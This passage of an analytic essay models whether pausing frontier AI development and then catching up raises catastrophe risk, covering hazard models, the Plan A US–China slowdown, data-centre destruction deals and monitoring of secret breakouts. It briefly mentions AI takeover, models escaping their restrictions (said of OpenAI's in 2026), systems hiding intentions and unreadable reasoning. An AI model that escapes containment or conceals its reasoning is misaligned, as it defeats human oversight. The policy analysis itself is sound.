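| Three-year pause, then speed 2 for two years | 4 | 5.7 | 8 | twofold |
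| Three-year pause, then speed 2 for one year and speed 1 for two | 4 | 4.8 | 6 | 1.5-fold |
| Three-year pause, then speed 1 for four years | 4 | 4 | 4 | none |

If the steady climb had a cumulative hazard of 0.1, or a 9.5% chance of catastrophe, full catch-up at p = 2 would raise the hazard to 0.4, or a 33% chance. Safety work during the pause would have to cut the hazard of every later step by three quarters to bring the chance back to 9.5%.

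Even that is too lenient, because safety research would also continue during a steady climb. Suppose this research cuts the remaining hazard by the same fraction every year, with or without the pause. With full catch-up at p = 2, the pause breaks even only if that fraction is about 51%, nearly a ninefold cut over three years. If developers catch up at speed 2, 27% a year is enough. The strength of the objection therefore depends heavily on how completely developers catch up, as well as on p.

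### The general theory

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) work out much of this for technology as a whole. They start with state hazard alone, which is the chance of catastrophe per year at a given level of technology. A faster civilisation spends less time at each level, so speeding up lowers the total hazard, unless hazard never falls towards zero and a catastrophe is certain anyway. If development stops for good while any hazard remains, catastrophe becomes certain in the long run.

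That argument is strong against a permanent halt but weak against a pause of a few years. At a hazard of 0.1% a year, roughly the present level in their illustrative simulation, a civilisation that stood still would have only a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years. A ten-year pause at that level would add about one percentage point of risk. In the simulation, the chance of long-term survival is about 65%, and jumping ten years ahead raises it by only 0.7 percentage points.

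Trammell and Aschenbrenner then add hazard from developing new technology, which they call transition risk. Leaving out any response by governments, the hazard per year is

hazard = constant · A^α · (dA/dt)^ζ

where A is the level of technology, α measures how much more dangerous advanced technologies are to develop, and ζ measures how sharply hazard rises with speed. ζ plays the same role as p above. If it is below 1, acceleration lowers total transition risk, and if it is above 1, acceleration raises it. At exactly 1 acceleration makes no difference, as in a game of Russian roulette where the players will pull the trigger a fixed number of times.

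Once governments have begun to limit the risk, acceleration can lower the total danger even when ζ is somewhat above 1. This is because richer societies will sacrifice more for safety, and faster development gives them more reason to do so at any moment. The result assumes that policy is optimal, which is a strong assumption about a government that has just let a pause collapse. It also relies on safety measures that protect against several dangers at once. Testing wastewater for new diseases, for example, costs the same however many laboratories a city has, whereas each laboratory needs its own protective equipment.

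The theory also assumes that everything speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which protection improves as time passes, regardless of when a dangerous technology arrives. In that case, developing the technology sooner can reduce the chance of survival to zero. AI policy may be closer to this example, since governments could slow frontier training while safety research and defences against cyberattacks continue.

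In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the least risky growth rate is typically positive and may easily be high. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a post on a business blog, takes this to mean that pausing only prolongs exposure to danger. But the paper, in a passage 2PM quotes, makes an exception for cases where hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. Faster growth then raises transition risk, and the safest rate may be finite.

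In a simple model, let v be the speed of progress, with a state hazard of h per year and a step hazard of k·v² per year. Each unit of progress then carries a total hazard of h/v + k·v, which is lowest when v = √(h/k). Going slower than that raises the total by prolonging the time spent in a dangerous state, while going faster raises it by increasing the step hazard. A pause followed by a jump can be too slow at first and then too fast.

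### Gan's 12-month pause

Gan applies this accounting to AI. The scenario is the 18-month takeoff described earlier. Hazard per month is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) · dF/dt] · exp(−S)

where F is capability, rising from 0 to 1 over the takeoff. The function h(F) is state hazard per month, k(F) is step hazard per unit of capability gained, and S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both kinds of hazard in the same proportion.

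Gan uses a 75% chance of catastrophe for a takeoff at full speed, a figure taken from an example by the AI Futures Project. This corresponds to a total hazard of H = 1.386, half of which Gan assumes is state hazard. Three quarters of the total hazard falls in the second half of the rise in capability, which takes only the last three months. Gan's companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), uses the same figures.

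To isolate the effect of speed, Gan supposes that safety research achieves nothing. The developer pauses for d months at capability F*, while its compute keeps doubling every six months. It then goes back to using its normal share of compute for research. The pause changes cumulative hazard by

ΔH = d · h(F*) − ∫ h(F) · t₀′(F) · C / (e^(γ·t₀(F)) + C) dF

with the integral running from F* to 1. Here t₀(F) is the month in which the developer would have reached capability F without a pause, and t₀′(F) is the time it would have spent there, in months per unit of capability. γ is the growth rate of research speed that comes from compute alone, which doubles every year. C measures the research capacity that the developer gave up by waiting, and equals e^(γz)·(e^(γd) − 1) for a pause that starts in month z.

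The first term is the state hazard of waiting, and the second is the state hazard the developer avoids by spending less time at each later level. For a 12-month pause at the start, C equals 1, so the developer passes through the first levels in half the usual time and the last ones in about three quarters of the usual time. Step hazard appears in neither term, because the developer covers the same range of capability with or without the pause.

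Waiting for 12 months at the start adds only 0.028 to H, because the model at that point is fairly harmless, with a state hazard of 0.00235 a month. State hazard is about 250 times as high by the end of takeoff, so passing through the later levels faster subtracts 0.201. Overall, H falls by 0.173, and the chance of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points, to about 70%.

So this pause helps because of catch-up growth, which the overhang objection treats as the danger. If the developer instead used its growing compute to repeat its old path at the old speed, as the replay identity allows, the pause would raise the risk by about 0.7 points.

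The result depends on when the pause starts. A later pause means waiting with a more dangerous model, and one that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk. A pause that starts in month 15 raises it by 7.7 points. With a takeoff of 36 months instead of 18, the early pause lowers the risk by only 2.3 points, and a pause must start by month 30 to be useful.

It also depends on state hazard rising steeply with capability. If the same total were spread evenly over the 18 months, the early pause would raise the risk by about 4.6 points, because it would still delay the end of takeoff by five months. A steep rise seems more plausible, since more capable models can do more harm, but nobody knows how steep it is.

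The 75% figure is on the pessimistic side. Gan cites forecasters who put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. The early pause removes about an eighth of the cumulative hazard whatever the starting risk, so it would lower a 25% risk by 2.7 percentage points and a 10% risk by 1.2.

In the same scenario, takeoff lasts 30 months instead of 18 if a rule cuts capability research from 50% to 7.7% of compute throughout. If safety research achieves nothing, the rule raises the risk by 5.4 points, because the developer spends longer at every level, including the most dangerous ones. If Gan's other assumptions hold, someone who thinks safety research is useless should therefore prefer an early pause with a quick catch-up to a steady slowdown.

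Slowing down does far more good if safety research works. Gan sets the productivity of safety research to match another judgement by the AI Futures Project, that a system of outside risk assessments could lower the risk from 75% to 40%. At that productivity, a month of research removes 8.3% of all later hazard. The steady slowdown, which also gives safety research a quarter of all compute, then lowers the risk by about 59 percentage points. In a companion paper on racing, Gan finds that a shared rule stretching takeoff to 69 months would lower the risk to about 4%. These figures reflect the judgements that went into the model, and nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes.

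### If danger rises faster than speed

Gan notes that the result favouring an early pause assumes that step hazard is proportional to speed (p = 1 in the example above). If hazard rose more than proportionally, faster catch-up could add risk, which Gan identifies as the overhang worry. Anyone who raises the overhang objection is therefore denying that hazard is proportional to speed.

If step hazard is proportional to speed to the power p, the same equations show how far p has to rise before the result reverses. The table gives the change in the risk of catastrophe, in percentage points, from a pause at the start of takeoff. It still assumes that safety research achieves nothing, and step hazard is scaled so that takeoff without a pause still has a 75% chance of catastrophe. Only the 12-month figure at p = 1 is Gan's own.

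| Exponent p | 12-month pause | 36-month pause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.7 | −13 |
| 1.5 | −1.1 | +5 |
| 2 | +2.7 | +20 |

The 12-month pause switches from lowering total hazard to raising it at about p = 1.6. At p = 2, the rush after the pause adds 0.29 of step hazard, more than the 0.17 of state hazard that the pause removes overall. The three-year pause switches at a lower exponent because the developer resumes at eight times its old speed, compared with twice after the 12-month pause. The three-year column assumes that compute grows 64-fold during the pause. The world's stock of chips would grow only about 17-fold if sales stayed on trend, so the true effect of a three-year pause would probably be smaller, whether it raised or lowered total hazard.

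Safety research can offset the extra danger. At p = 2, the 12-month pause breaks even if that research lowers the hazard afterward by about 8%, and the three-year pause breaks even if the reduction is 55%. A developer that pauses for 12 months and then catches up still reaches the dangerous later levels five or six months later than it would have without the pause, which gives researchers more time. For the 12-month pause to break even, safety research would need to be only about a sixth as productive as Gan's fitted value. For the three-year pause, it would need to be about two fifths as productive.

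In this model, an overhang removes some of the benefit of slowing whenever p is above 1. For slowing to make things worse overall, safety research must also be much less productive than the AI Futures Project's judgements imply. Belrose believes this about research on weak models, and so accepts both parts of the argument. Someone who expects research during a pause to be productive can accept that p is 2 and still favour a one-year pause.

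### What the exponent might be

Nobody has measured p. If each new model carries a separate risk that doesn't depend on when developers build it, p is 1. If one safety measure can protect against several models at once, as wastewater testing covers several laboratories, p may be below 1. A good system for detecting AI agents that break out of their restrictions might be one such measure, since a company could use it on every model it trains.

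Belrose's argument implies a value above 1, because developers who move too fast to learn from each model know less when they take later steps. Institutions have a similar problem if a regulator has to examine four new models in the time it normally takes to examine one.

The size of each step also matters, and a single exponent for speed doesn't capture it. In the earlier example, a developer could multiply its effective compute by twelve through six models in two years or through one large training run after a pause. If the danger of a run is proportional to the size of the step, measured in orders of magnitude, the two routes are equally dangerous. If danger rises with the square of the step, the single run is six times as dangerous as the six smaller runs combined. If every run is equally dangerous regardless of step size, the single run carries only a sixth of the danger, though that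 assumption seems implausible for a twelvefold increase.

The exponent probably also varies with the size of the speed-up. Developers who move twice as fast can still test each model before they build the next, perhaps with the help of AI. At eight times the speed, they may have to skip most of that testing. The exponent may therefore be close to 1 for small speed-ups and well above 1 for large ones, which would make a short pause much less risky than a long one.

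Records of AI incidents could provide some evidence about p. If a company's models started to improve twice as fast, incidents per month would double if p = 1 and quadruple if p = 2. But companies also change how they look for incidents, and minor failures may follow a different pattern from catastrophes.

### Which months matter most

So far, a month of safety research has been worth the same whenever it happens. Gan gives a formula for whether one more month of waiting pays at a particular moment:

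value of a month = m · A − w

Here m is the fraction of later hazard that a month of research removes, A is the cumulative hazard still ahead (not the technology level, as in the previous formulas), and w is the hazard of standing still for that month. The formula leaves out any catch-up by assuming that the developer follows the same path at the same speed after the pause. At the start of takeoff, a one-month pause reduces cumulative hazard by 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117, which lowers the chance of catastrophe by about three percentage points. The benefit shrinks as takeoff goes on and becomes negative just before month 16, because keeping the current model is then dangerous and little hazard remains for new knowledge to prevent.

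Bostrom reaches a different view of timing by varying the pace of safety research. In the basic version of his model, launching superintelligence is a single gamble that gets safer as research advances, but people keep dying of ordinary causes during the wait. Launching early is best if safety progress is very fast, because the launch soon becomes safe, or very slow, because waiting barely reduces the risk. The best launch date is latest when progress is slow but still useful.

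The multiphase version divides the wait into a period before AGI and a period between AGI and full deployment. Safety research goes fastest early in the second period, so extra time helps more once nearly dangerous systems exist. The resulting policy, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to develop AGI quickly and then deploy it slowly.

As a hypothetical example of how this affects the overhang dispute, suppose safety research cuts the remaining hazard by 10% a year before AGI and by 10% a month in the first months after it. A three-year pause before AGI would then lower the hazard by 27%. If the resulting overhang made developers rush and lose three months of the later period, they would forgo the same 27% reduction, and the pause would have no net benefit. This would be true even if p = 1, because the lost research time would cancel the gain even if speed itself added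 no danger.

Gan tests a milder version of the idea, with a 12-month pause in which the freed research compute goes to safety. After the pause, the developer continues along its original path without making up the lost time. If the productivity of safety research stays constant, pausing immediately is best and lowers the risk from 75% to 15%. Pausing immediately is still best if productivity triples over the course of takeoff. Waiting is noticeably better only if, in addition to that tripling, half of what researchers learn from early models stops being useful for the last ones. In that case, it is best to start the pause just after month nine, which lowers the risk by 48 percentage points, compared with 45 for starting immediately.

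A threefold rise is far smaller than the one in the invented example, and a sharper rise would strengthen the case for waiting. But a late pause also carries a risk that an early one avoids. At the end of a full-speed takeoff in Gan's scenario, state hazard alone is about 0.6 a month, so holding the final model for a month without making it safer would carry a 45% chance of catastrophe. Bostrom's late pause comes before full deployment, which should keep that hazard lower if developers can contain the model while they study it. OpenAI's models got past their restrictions twice in 2026, so developers can't assume containment will work.

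## What happens if restraint ends suddenly

Unused chips and methods become dangerous only when a rule lapses, a developer evades it, or the agreement behind it breaks down. The expected net safety gain from slowing down is B − pJ, where B is the safety gained by slowing down, p is the chance that restraint ends in one of these ways, and J is the extra danger from the resulting jump in capabilities.

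### How restraint can end

A rule with an end date gives the most warning. Regulators can raise the limits in stages before that date, and safety researchers know how long they have. But developers also know the date and can prepare a very large training run to start as soon as the rule ends.

A government may repeal limits on AI development with only weeks of notice. A new government may think the danger is exaggerated, or companies may persuade the existing one to lift them. Davidson points out in an essay for Forethought that Nvidia successfully lobbied the US government to remove export controls on its chips.

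An international agreement can also fail because one country leaves, as Japan left the naval treaties. The others then have little reason to stay, and they all resume development at once, distrusting each other. If one developer instead uses the overhang in secret while the rest are still waiting, they may find out only when it is far ahead.

Restraint can also end gradually. One commenter on AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario built around a deal between the United States and China, imagines an Indian company that publishes too little about a new training method. Its model seems slightly smarter, but standard tests don't show it. By the time an overworked American regulator looks into it, European and American companies have copied the method, and nobody wants a diplomatic fight over it. The commenter doubts that such regulation could slow algorithmic progress more than twofold. Such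 a failure wastes much of the time the deal was meant to gain, but it releases the overhang slowly.

Such disputes could be hard to settle if, as the critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues, the plan explains in detail how governments would see each other's compute but has no actual procedures for making decisions.

Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that the scenario's authors put the chance of the agreement collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years at roughly 48%. If the risk is the same every year, that is about 6% a year, or 18% over the first three years. The chance of a sudden jump should be lower, because some impaired agreements would weaken gradually.

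### Why a temporary ban might never end

Jeffrey Heninger's essay for AI Impacts argues that governments rarely end a ban completely, which is a reason to expect a low p. Legislators have a mandate to answer problems with new laws and less incentive to work on repeals. When a temporary ban is about to expire, the coalition that won it still exists and now has the status quo on its side, while the banned industry has probably lost money and influence. Even parties that win elections after campaigning to repeal a law often struggle to do so. If a ban does end, it tends to be replaced by stricter rules than existed before the ban, as happened with recombinant DNA.

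This argument fits a domestic ban on AI research better than the other kinds of restraint. Under a training cap, AI companies would keep selling access to their existing models and have plenty of money for lobbying. An international agreement is also easier to end than a law, because one important member can break it by leaving.

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, sees the persistence of bans as a danger in itself. In 2023 he estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would impose restrictions on advanced AI that delayed its spread by more than ten years and had no predictable end date. One of his examples is Germany's three-month moratorium on nuclear energy after the Fukushima accident in 2011, which became part of a complete phase-out. Another is the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests, which led to a treaty in 1963. The test moratorium is also evidence that restraint can end suddenly, because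 the Soviet Union broke it in 1961 with a large series of explosions.

Barnett expects governments to extend a pause on AI partly because nobody can prove that a new system isn't hiding its intentions. If everyone can see that lifting the pause would cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities, governments may also be afraid to lift it, and the overhang would keep growing while they wait.

Barnett thinks an indefinite pause would probably do more harm than good, but he is unsure about a brief one. The price of computation has halved every two to three years, so even a ban that made chips about ten times as expensive might lose its effect within a decade. He fears that governments could sustain a pause for much longer only with something like a worldwide police state.

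A pause can't both last forever and end in a jump, so someone who worries about both outcomes has to divide the probability between them. But a pause can last for decades and then fail. Strong political support for a ban lowers p in any given year, while the long delay raises J.

### Plan A

The main current example of a long slowdown is Plan A, the agreement described in *AI 2040*. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported the plan's publication on July 9, 2026, and its central recommendation that the United States and China agree to a "verified slowdown". The AI Futures Project presents the plan as advice, not a forecast. According to Friedman, the plan's individual authors give it a 3% to 15% chance of happening.

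In the scenario, a deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Countries first declare their compute and stop all new training runs, as hardlyworking1 explains in *Executive summary*, an unofficial guide to the plan. After long negotiations, they resume training under a rule that companies must publish their algorithms but can keep their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) private.

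From then on, AI improves mainly because companies use more compute, while the participating countries decide which new algorithms are too dangerous to use. In about 2035, when AI matches top human experts at almost all tasks, capability growth almost stops for five years.

Under the plan, the countries let production of compute and robots grow at most fourfold each year. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favourable review, puts the American limit for 2032 at the equivalent of 5 billion H100 chips.

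### The dry tinder critique

Davidson's essay for Forethought compares this growing stock of compute to dry tinder. In the analogy, a city stops a fire at its gates and then builds huge flammable structures to study it. If the fire gets in later, it spreads much faster than it would have before.

Davidson bases the numbers on the plan's assumptions. The stock of compute grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, reaching roughly 100 times its 2030 level. It grows about another hundredfold by 2040, with one more year at that rate and six slower years, reaching 10,000 times its 2030 level. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the deal collapsed in 2033, the explosion would therefore be 5 × 5 = 25 times as fast as without a deal. If it collapsed in 2040, the explosion would be 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 times as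 fast, which he rounds to 600.

These figures imply an elasticity of 0.7. Gan's value of 0.5 would reduce the speed-ups to 10x and 100x. The table shows the effect on an explosion that would have taken a year with 2030 compute.

| Elasticity | Speed-up in 2033 | Length in 2033 | Speed-up in 2040 | Length in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 25 | 15 days | 625 | 14 hours |
| 0.5 | 10 | 5 weeks | 100 | 4 days |
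| 0.3 | 4 | 3 months | 16 | 3 weeks |

Growth in compute is also uncertain. The plan gives a range for growth after 2034, and using either end of that range would change the figure of 625 to about 240 or 1,600.

Banned software adds to the danger because the deal allows researchers to keep discovering algorithms as long as they publish them. A country that broke the deal could immediately use all the algorithms that the others had agreed not to use. More countries and companies would also have enough compute for a dangerously fast intelligence explosion. A secret project with only 0.5% of the world's chips in 2040 would have 50 times as much compute as the whole world had in 2030.

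Davidson thinks an overhang could destabilise an agreement to slow AI development, as well as make its collapse more dangerous. If one project could reach superintelligence within a week, every government would fear that somebody else was about to try, and would be tempted to go first.

### How far to trust the speed-ups

As a commenter on the forum version of the Forethought essay points out, these figures ignore steps that take a fixed time regardless of the number of chips. If waiting for experimental results makes up a tenth of the year-long explosion, the explosion would still last more than five weeks even if everything else took no time. If the unavoidable waiting makes up only 1%, the explosion could be over in about four days.

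The speed-ups are also a little too high if compute would have kept growing during the takeoff anyway. In Gan's 18-month scenario with an elasticity of 0.5, starting with 100 times the compute shortens the takeoff to about three months, making it 6 times as fast rather than 10. Starting with 10,000 times the compute shortens it to about ten days, making it 57 times as fast.

Even with both corrections, the explosion would be very fast if the deal collapsed late. A bigger uncertainty is when the explosion would have happened without a deal. Davidson compares 2033 and 2040 with 2030, which is the right comparison if superintelligence would otherwise have arrived around then. If it would have taken until the late 2030s, companies would have bought many of the same chips in the meantime, and the deal would have caused only part of the speed-up.

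*Plan A by AI 2040* questions whether speed is the main source of danger. Its reviewer expects the risk to depend on how much people know about aligning AI when the explosion begins, and that knowledge would grow during the deal. People and AI systems would also have some influence over the explosion's speed, so it need not go as fast as the hardware allows. This is a fair reply to an argument based only on speed, but governments racing after a broken deal would be under great pressure to use all their compute.

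Davidson accepts that the extra speed matters little to people who, like Yudkowsky and Soares, already expect an ordinary intelligence explosion to kill everyone. He is more concerned about a world in which a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion and the risk of extinction was only 10%. In that world, the deal could create a danger that would not otherwise exist.

Suppose the deal has the estimated 48% chance of collapsing, cuts the risk of catastrophe to a fifth of its original level if it holds, and always leads to a race if it collapses. The deal lowers the overall risk as long as that race is less than about 1.9 times as dangerous as a race without a deal. Someone who starts from a 10% risk should reject the deal if a collapse would raise the risk above 19%. From a starting risk of 25%, the limit is 47%. Anyone who starts above about 54% should accept the deal even if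 every collapse ended in catastrophe.

### Destroying the data centres if the deal fails

The plan acknowledges that such a collapse could leave the world in more danger than if AI development had never slowed. It therefore proposes making the growth in compute reversible, a principle that *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* lists alongside buying time, publishing research and spreading AI widely.

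Under a proposed deal called mutually assured compute destruction, the United States would build almost all its new data centres in Mongolia, where China could easily destroy them, and China would build its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular permission from the other to keep running. If either side broke the deal, both would lose their new compute and fall back on a reserve matching what they had before the deal. If this worked, most of the hardware overhang would disappear just as restraint ended, although the new algorithms would remain.

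Davidson raises three doubts about it in the Forethought essay. The first is whether inspectors would detect a violation in time. They would have a few days to notice and respond if an intelligence explosion took two weeks, but almost no time if it took 14 hours. They might also face an opponent with millions of expert-level AI systems looking for weaknesses in the monitoring.

He also doubts whether the other side could destroy the compute quickly enough once it knew. This is harder with more than two powers. If Europe caught up, and China could reach some of its data centres but the United States could not, the United States would have to trust China to destroy them.

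The third doubt, which concerns him most, is whether a government would go through with the destruction. Nuclear deterrence works because each side fears retaliation. If the same fear stopped China from destroying American data centres after a violation, the deal would be unenforceable. The destruction would also have to include chip factories and robots, or a country could soon rebuild its compute. By then, those factories and robots might make up most of the physical economy.

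China would have a further reason to hesitate. The plan gives it about half as much compute as the United States by 2040, but the reserves would leave it with only a tenth as much. Davidson also worries that if nobody destroys anything, China would enter the race with far more compute relative to the United States than it has today, and with access to all the published algorithms.

The locations were chosen partly to make hesitation less likely. A country that can't defend its data centres has a reason to destroy them itself before a rival seizes them, so no one has to launch an attack. This helps with the second doubt more than the third, because somebody still has to decide to give up enormously valuable property within days.

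Davidson suggests that reliable AI systems could carry out the threat without waiting for human approval. That would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could then destroy much of the world economy. Automating the threat would also give AI one of the most important decisions, even though the plan is meant to keep people in control of AI.

Politics could intervene much earlier. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes a critic who can't imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres located there because Canada is an easy target. Mowshowitz doesn't think this is an especially hard part of the problem if the money is good enough.

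Better verification could make the deal more stable over time. Plan A predicts reliable lie detectors for people by the later 2030s, which leaders could use to prove they were not cheating. The reviewer in *Plan A by AI 2040* gives about a 70% chance that lie detection will be reliable in time, which leaves a substantial chance that the deal would have to work without it.

### How a rival's catch-up time shrinks

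Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* also models how the time to respond to a violation changes while both countries obey a pause. The weaker country starts six months behind, and the gap in capability stays the same while compute keeps growing. The weaker country then secretly resumes research while the leader is still paused.

| Month in which the rival secretly resumes | Months it needs to reach the leader's frozen level | Monitoring needed, in expected findings per month |
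|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 |

The middle column measures only how long the rival takes, from the month it resumes, to catch up with a leader that has stopped. It doesn't show how long an agreement would last or how soon the rival would reach superintelligence. In Gan's example, a rival that cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause overtakes the waiting leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still completes the takeoff first, in month 39.6. Being overtaken is therefore a disaster only if the rival can do something decisive with a temporary lead.

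Gan then asks when both countries would find an agreement worth keeping. In the example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, a race is worth 1, and a successful secret breakout is worth 3.2. If inspectors make m findings a month on average, the chance of catching a violation within w months is 1 − exp(−mw). Cheating doesn't pay if

m ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1) / (2.5 − 1)] / w = 0.383 / w

Monitoring costs each country 27m, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from avoiding a race, so m can't exceed 0.056. Monitoring within that limit can deter cheating only if w is at least 6.9 months. The rival's catch-up time falls below 6.9 months in month 18.9, after which the countries would no longer pay for enough monitoring to deter cheating.

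Gan chose these values as illustrations, and the date is very sensitive to them. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement remains worthwhile until month 31.8. If it costs twice as much, the agreement never works. A two-month delay between discovering a violation and restarting research makes the date earlier, at month 10.9. If both countries also carry out the same verified safety research, the date moves later, to month 25.5, because cooperation becomes safer and so more valuable.

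Monitoring can also deter a rival without being able to stop it. The minimum monitoring needed to make cheating unprofitable catches it in time in only 32% of cases. A government that was desperate or badly misjudged its chances might still cheat, and would probably succeed.

By this measure, Plan A's five-year pause looks much too long if compute quadruples every year, as Gan assumes. But Plan A expects the stock of compute to grow only 1.3-fold to twofold a year after 2034. In the middle of that range, with the same elasticity, research capacity would take about 57 months to grow as much as it does in Gan's first 18.9 months. If Gan's other assumptions hold, the agreement could then last for most of the planned pause.

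Plan A would also make the two countries more alike, which shortens the time to respond. In Gan's example, much of the weaker country's progress comes from copying the leader, and that progress slows as the gap narrows. At the start of the pause, a rival still six months behind but with as much research capacity as the leader needs only 4.4 months to catch up. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, more than either country would pay for at the original cost. China would still have less compute than the United States under Plan A, but published algorithms and faster Chinese growth would bring the two countries closer in research capacity.

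### Growing hardware or improving software

Davidson's alternative to Plan A is to ban new compute and new chip factories, and let AI improve slowly through better software. A smaller overhang would then build up. In Gan's model, the time a rival needs to catch up would also stop shrinking, because it shrinks only when compute grows.

Plan A favors hardware growth for several reasons. Inspectors can count and guard chips, but published algorithms reach everyone, including secret projects. Keeping algorithms secret would prevent outside researchers from checking whether AI systems are safe. Extra compute also lets companies choose safer methods that are less efficient. For example, they could run very large models that reason in readable text instead of smaller, more efficient models that might reason in a form people can't follow. Finally, more capable AI could do more of the safety research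 during the slowdown.

In the Forethought essay, Davidson agrees that growth through compute is probably safer while the deal holds, and calls the advantage of readable reasoning "a big deal". But he thinks researchers will eventually have to learn to align the less readable systems, and he isn't sure which approach is better overall. He would reduce the danger from secret projects by improving security and favouring algorithms that work well only with a lot of compute.

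He leans towards starting with software because it keeps more options open. If software growth turned out too dangerous, countries could still build more chips, although that would take time. If they started with hardware and then found they couldn't verify the deal, they would have to destroy data centres and factories that people had come to depend on.

That comparison leaves out one way software is harder to reverse than hardware. Governments can destroy a chip factory, however reluctantly, but thousands of researchers would still know a published algorithm. Starting with software therefore keeps the options open only if the algorithms stay secret or are useless without a large stock of chips. The choice depends on whether governments would find it harder to keep algorithms away from secret projects or to destroy their own compute in a crisis.

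Some people who discussed the plan with the AI Futures Project would restrict hardware more than the plan does. A commenter who had worked on the scenario favours heavily limiting compute while letting algorithms advance, and thinks this alone could gain 15 to 30 years in many possible worlds. The AI Futures Project considers this one of about five plans that can compete with its own.

Another commenter proposes that governments destroy many existing chips and dismantle the industry that makes them, an option that MIRI considered and rejected. The commenter expects rebuilding to take 10 to 20 years, which would leave time to negotiate a new agreement if the first one failed.

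One of Plan A's authors replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that it would make secret projects more powerful. A hidden stock of 100,000 chips could give its owner a decisive lead in a world that had destroyed most of its chips, especially if a few researchers had kept improving algorithms for ten years, but would give little advantage in a world full of data centres. The commenter thinks that spies would probably discover such a project, and that a government serious enough to blow up its own chip factories would be willing to bomb it.
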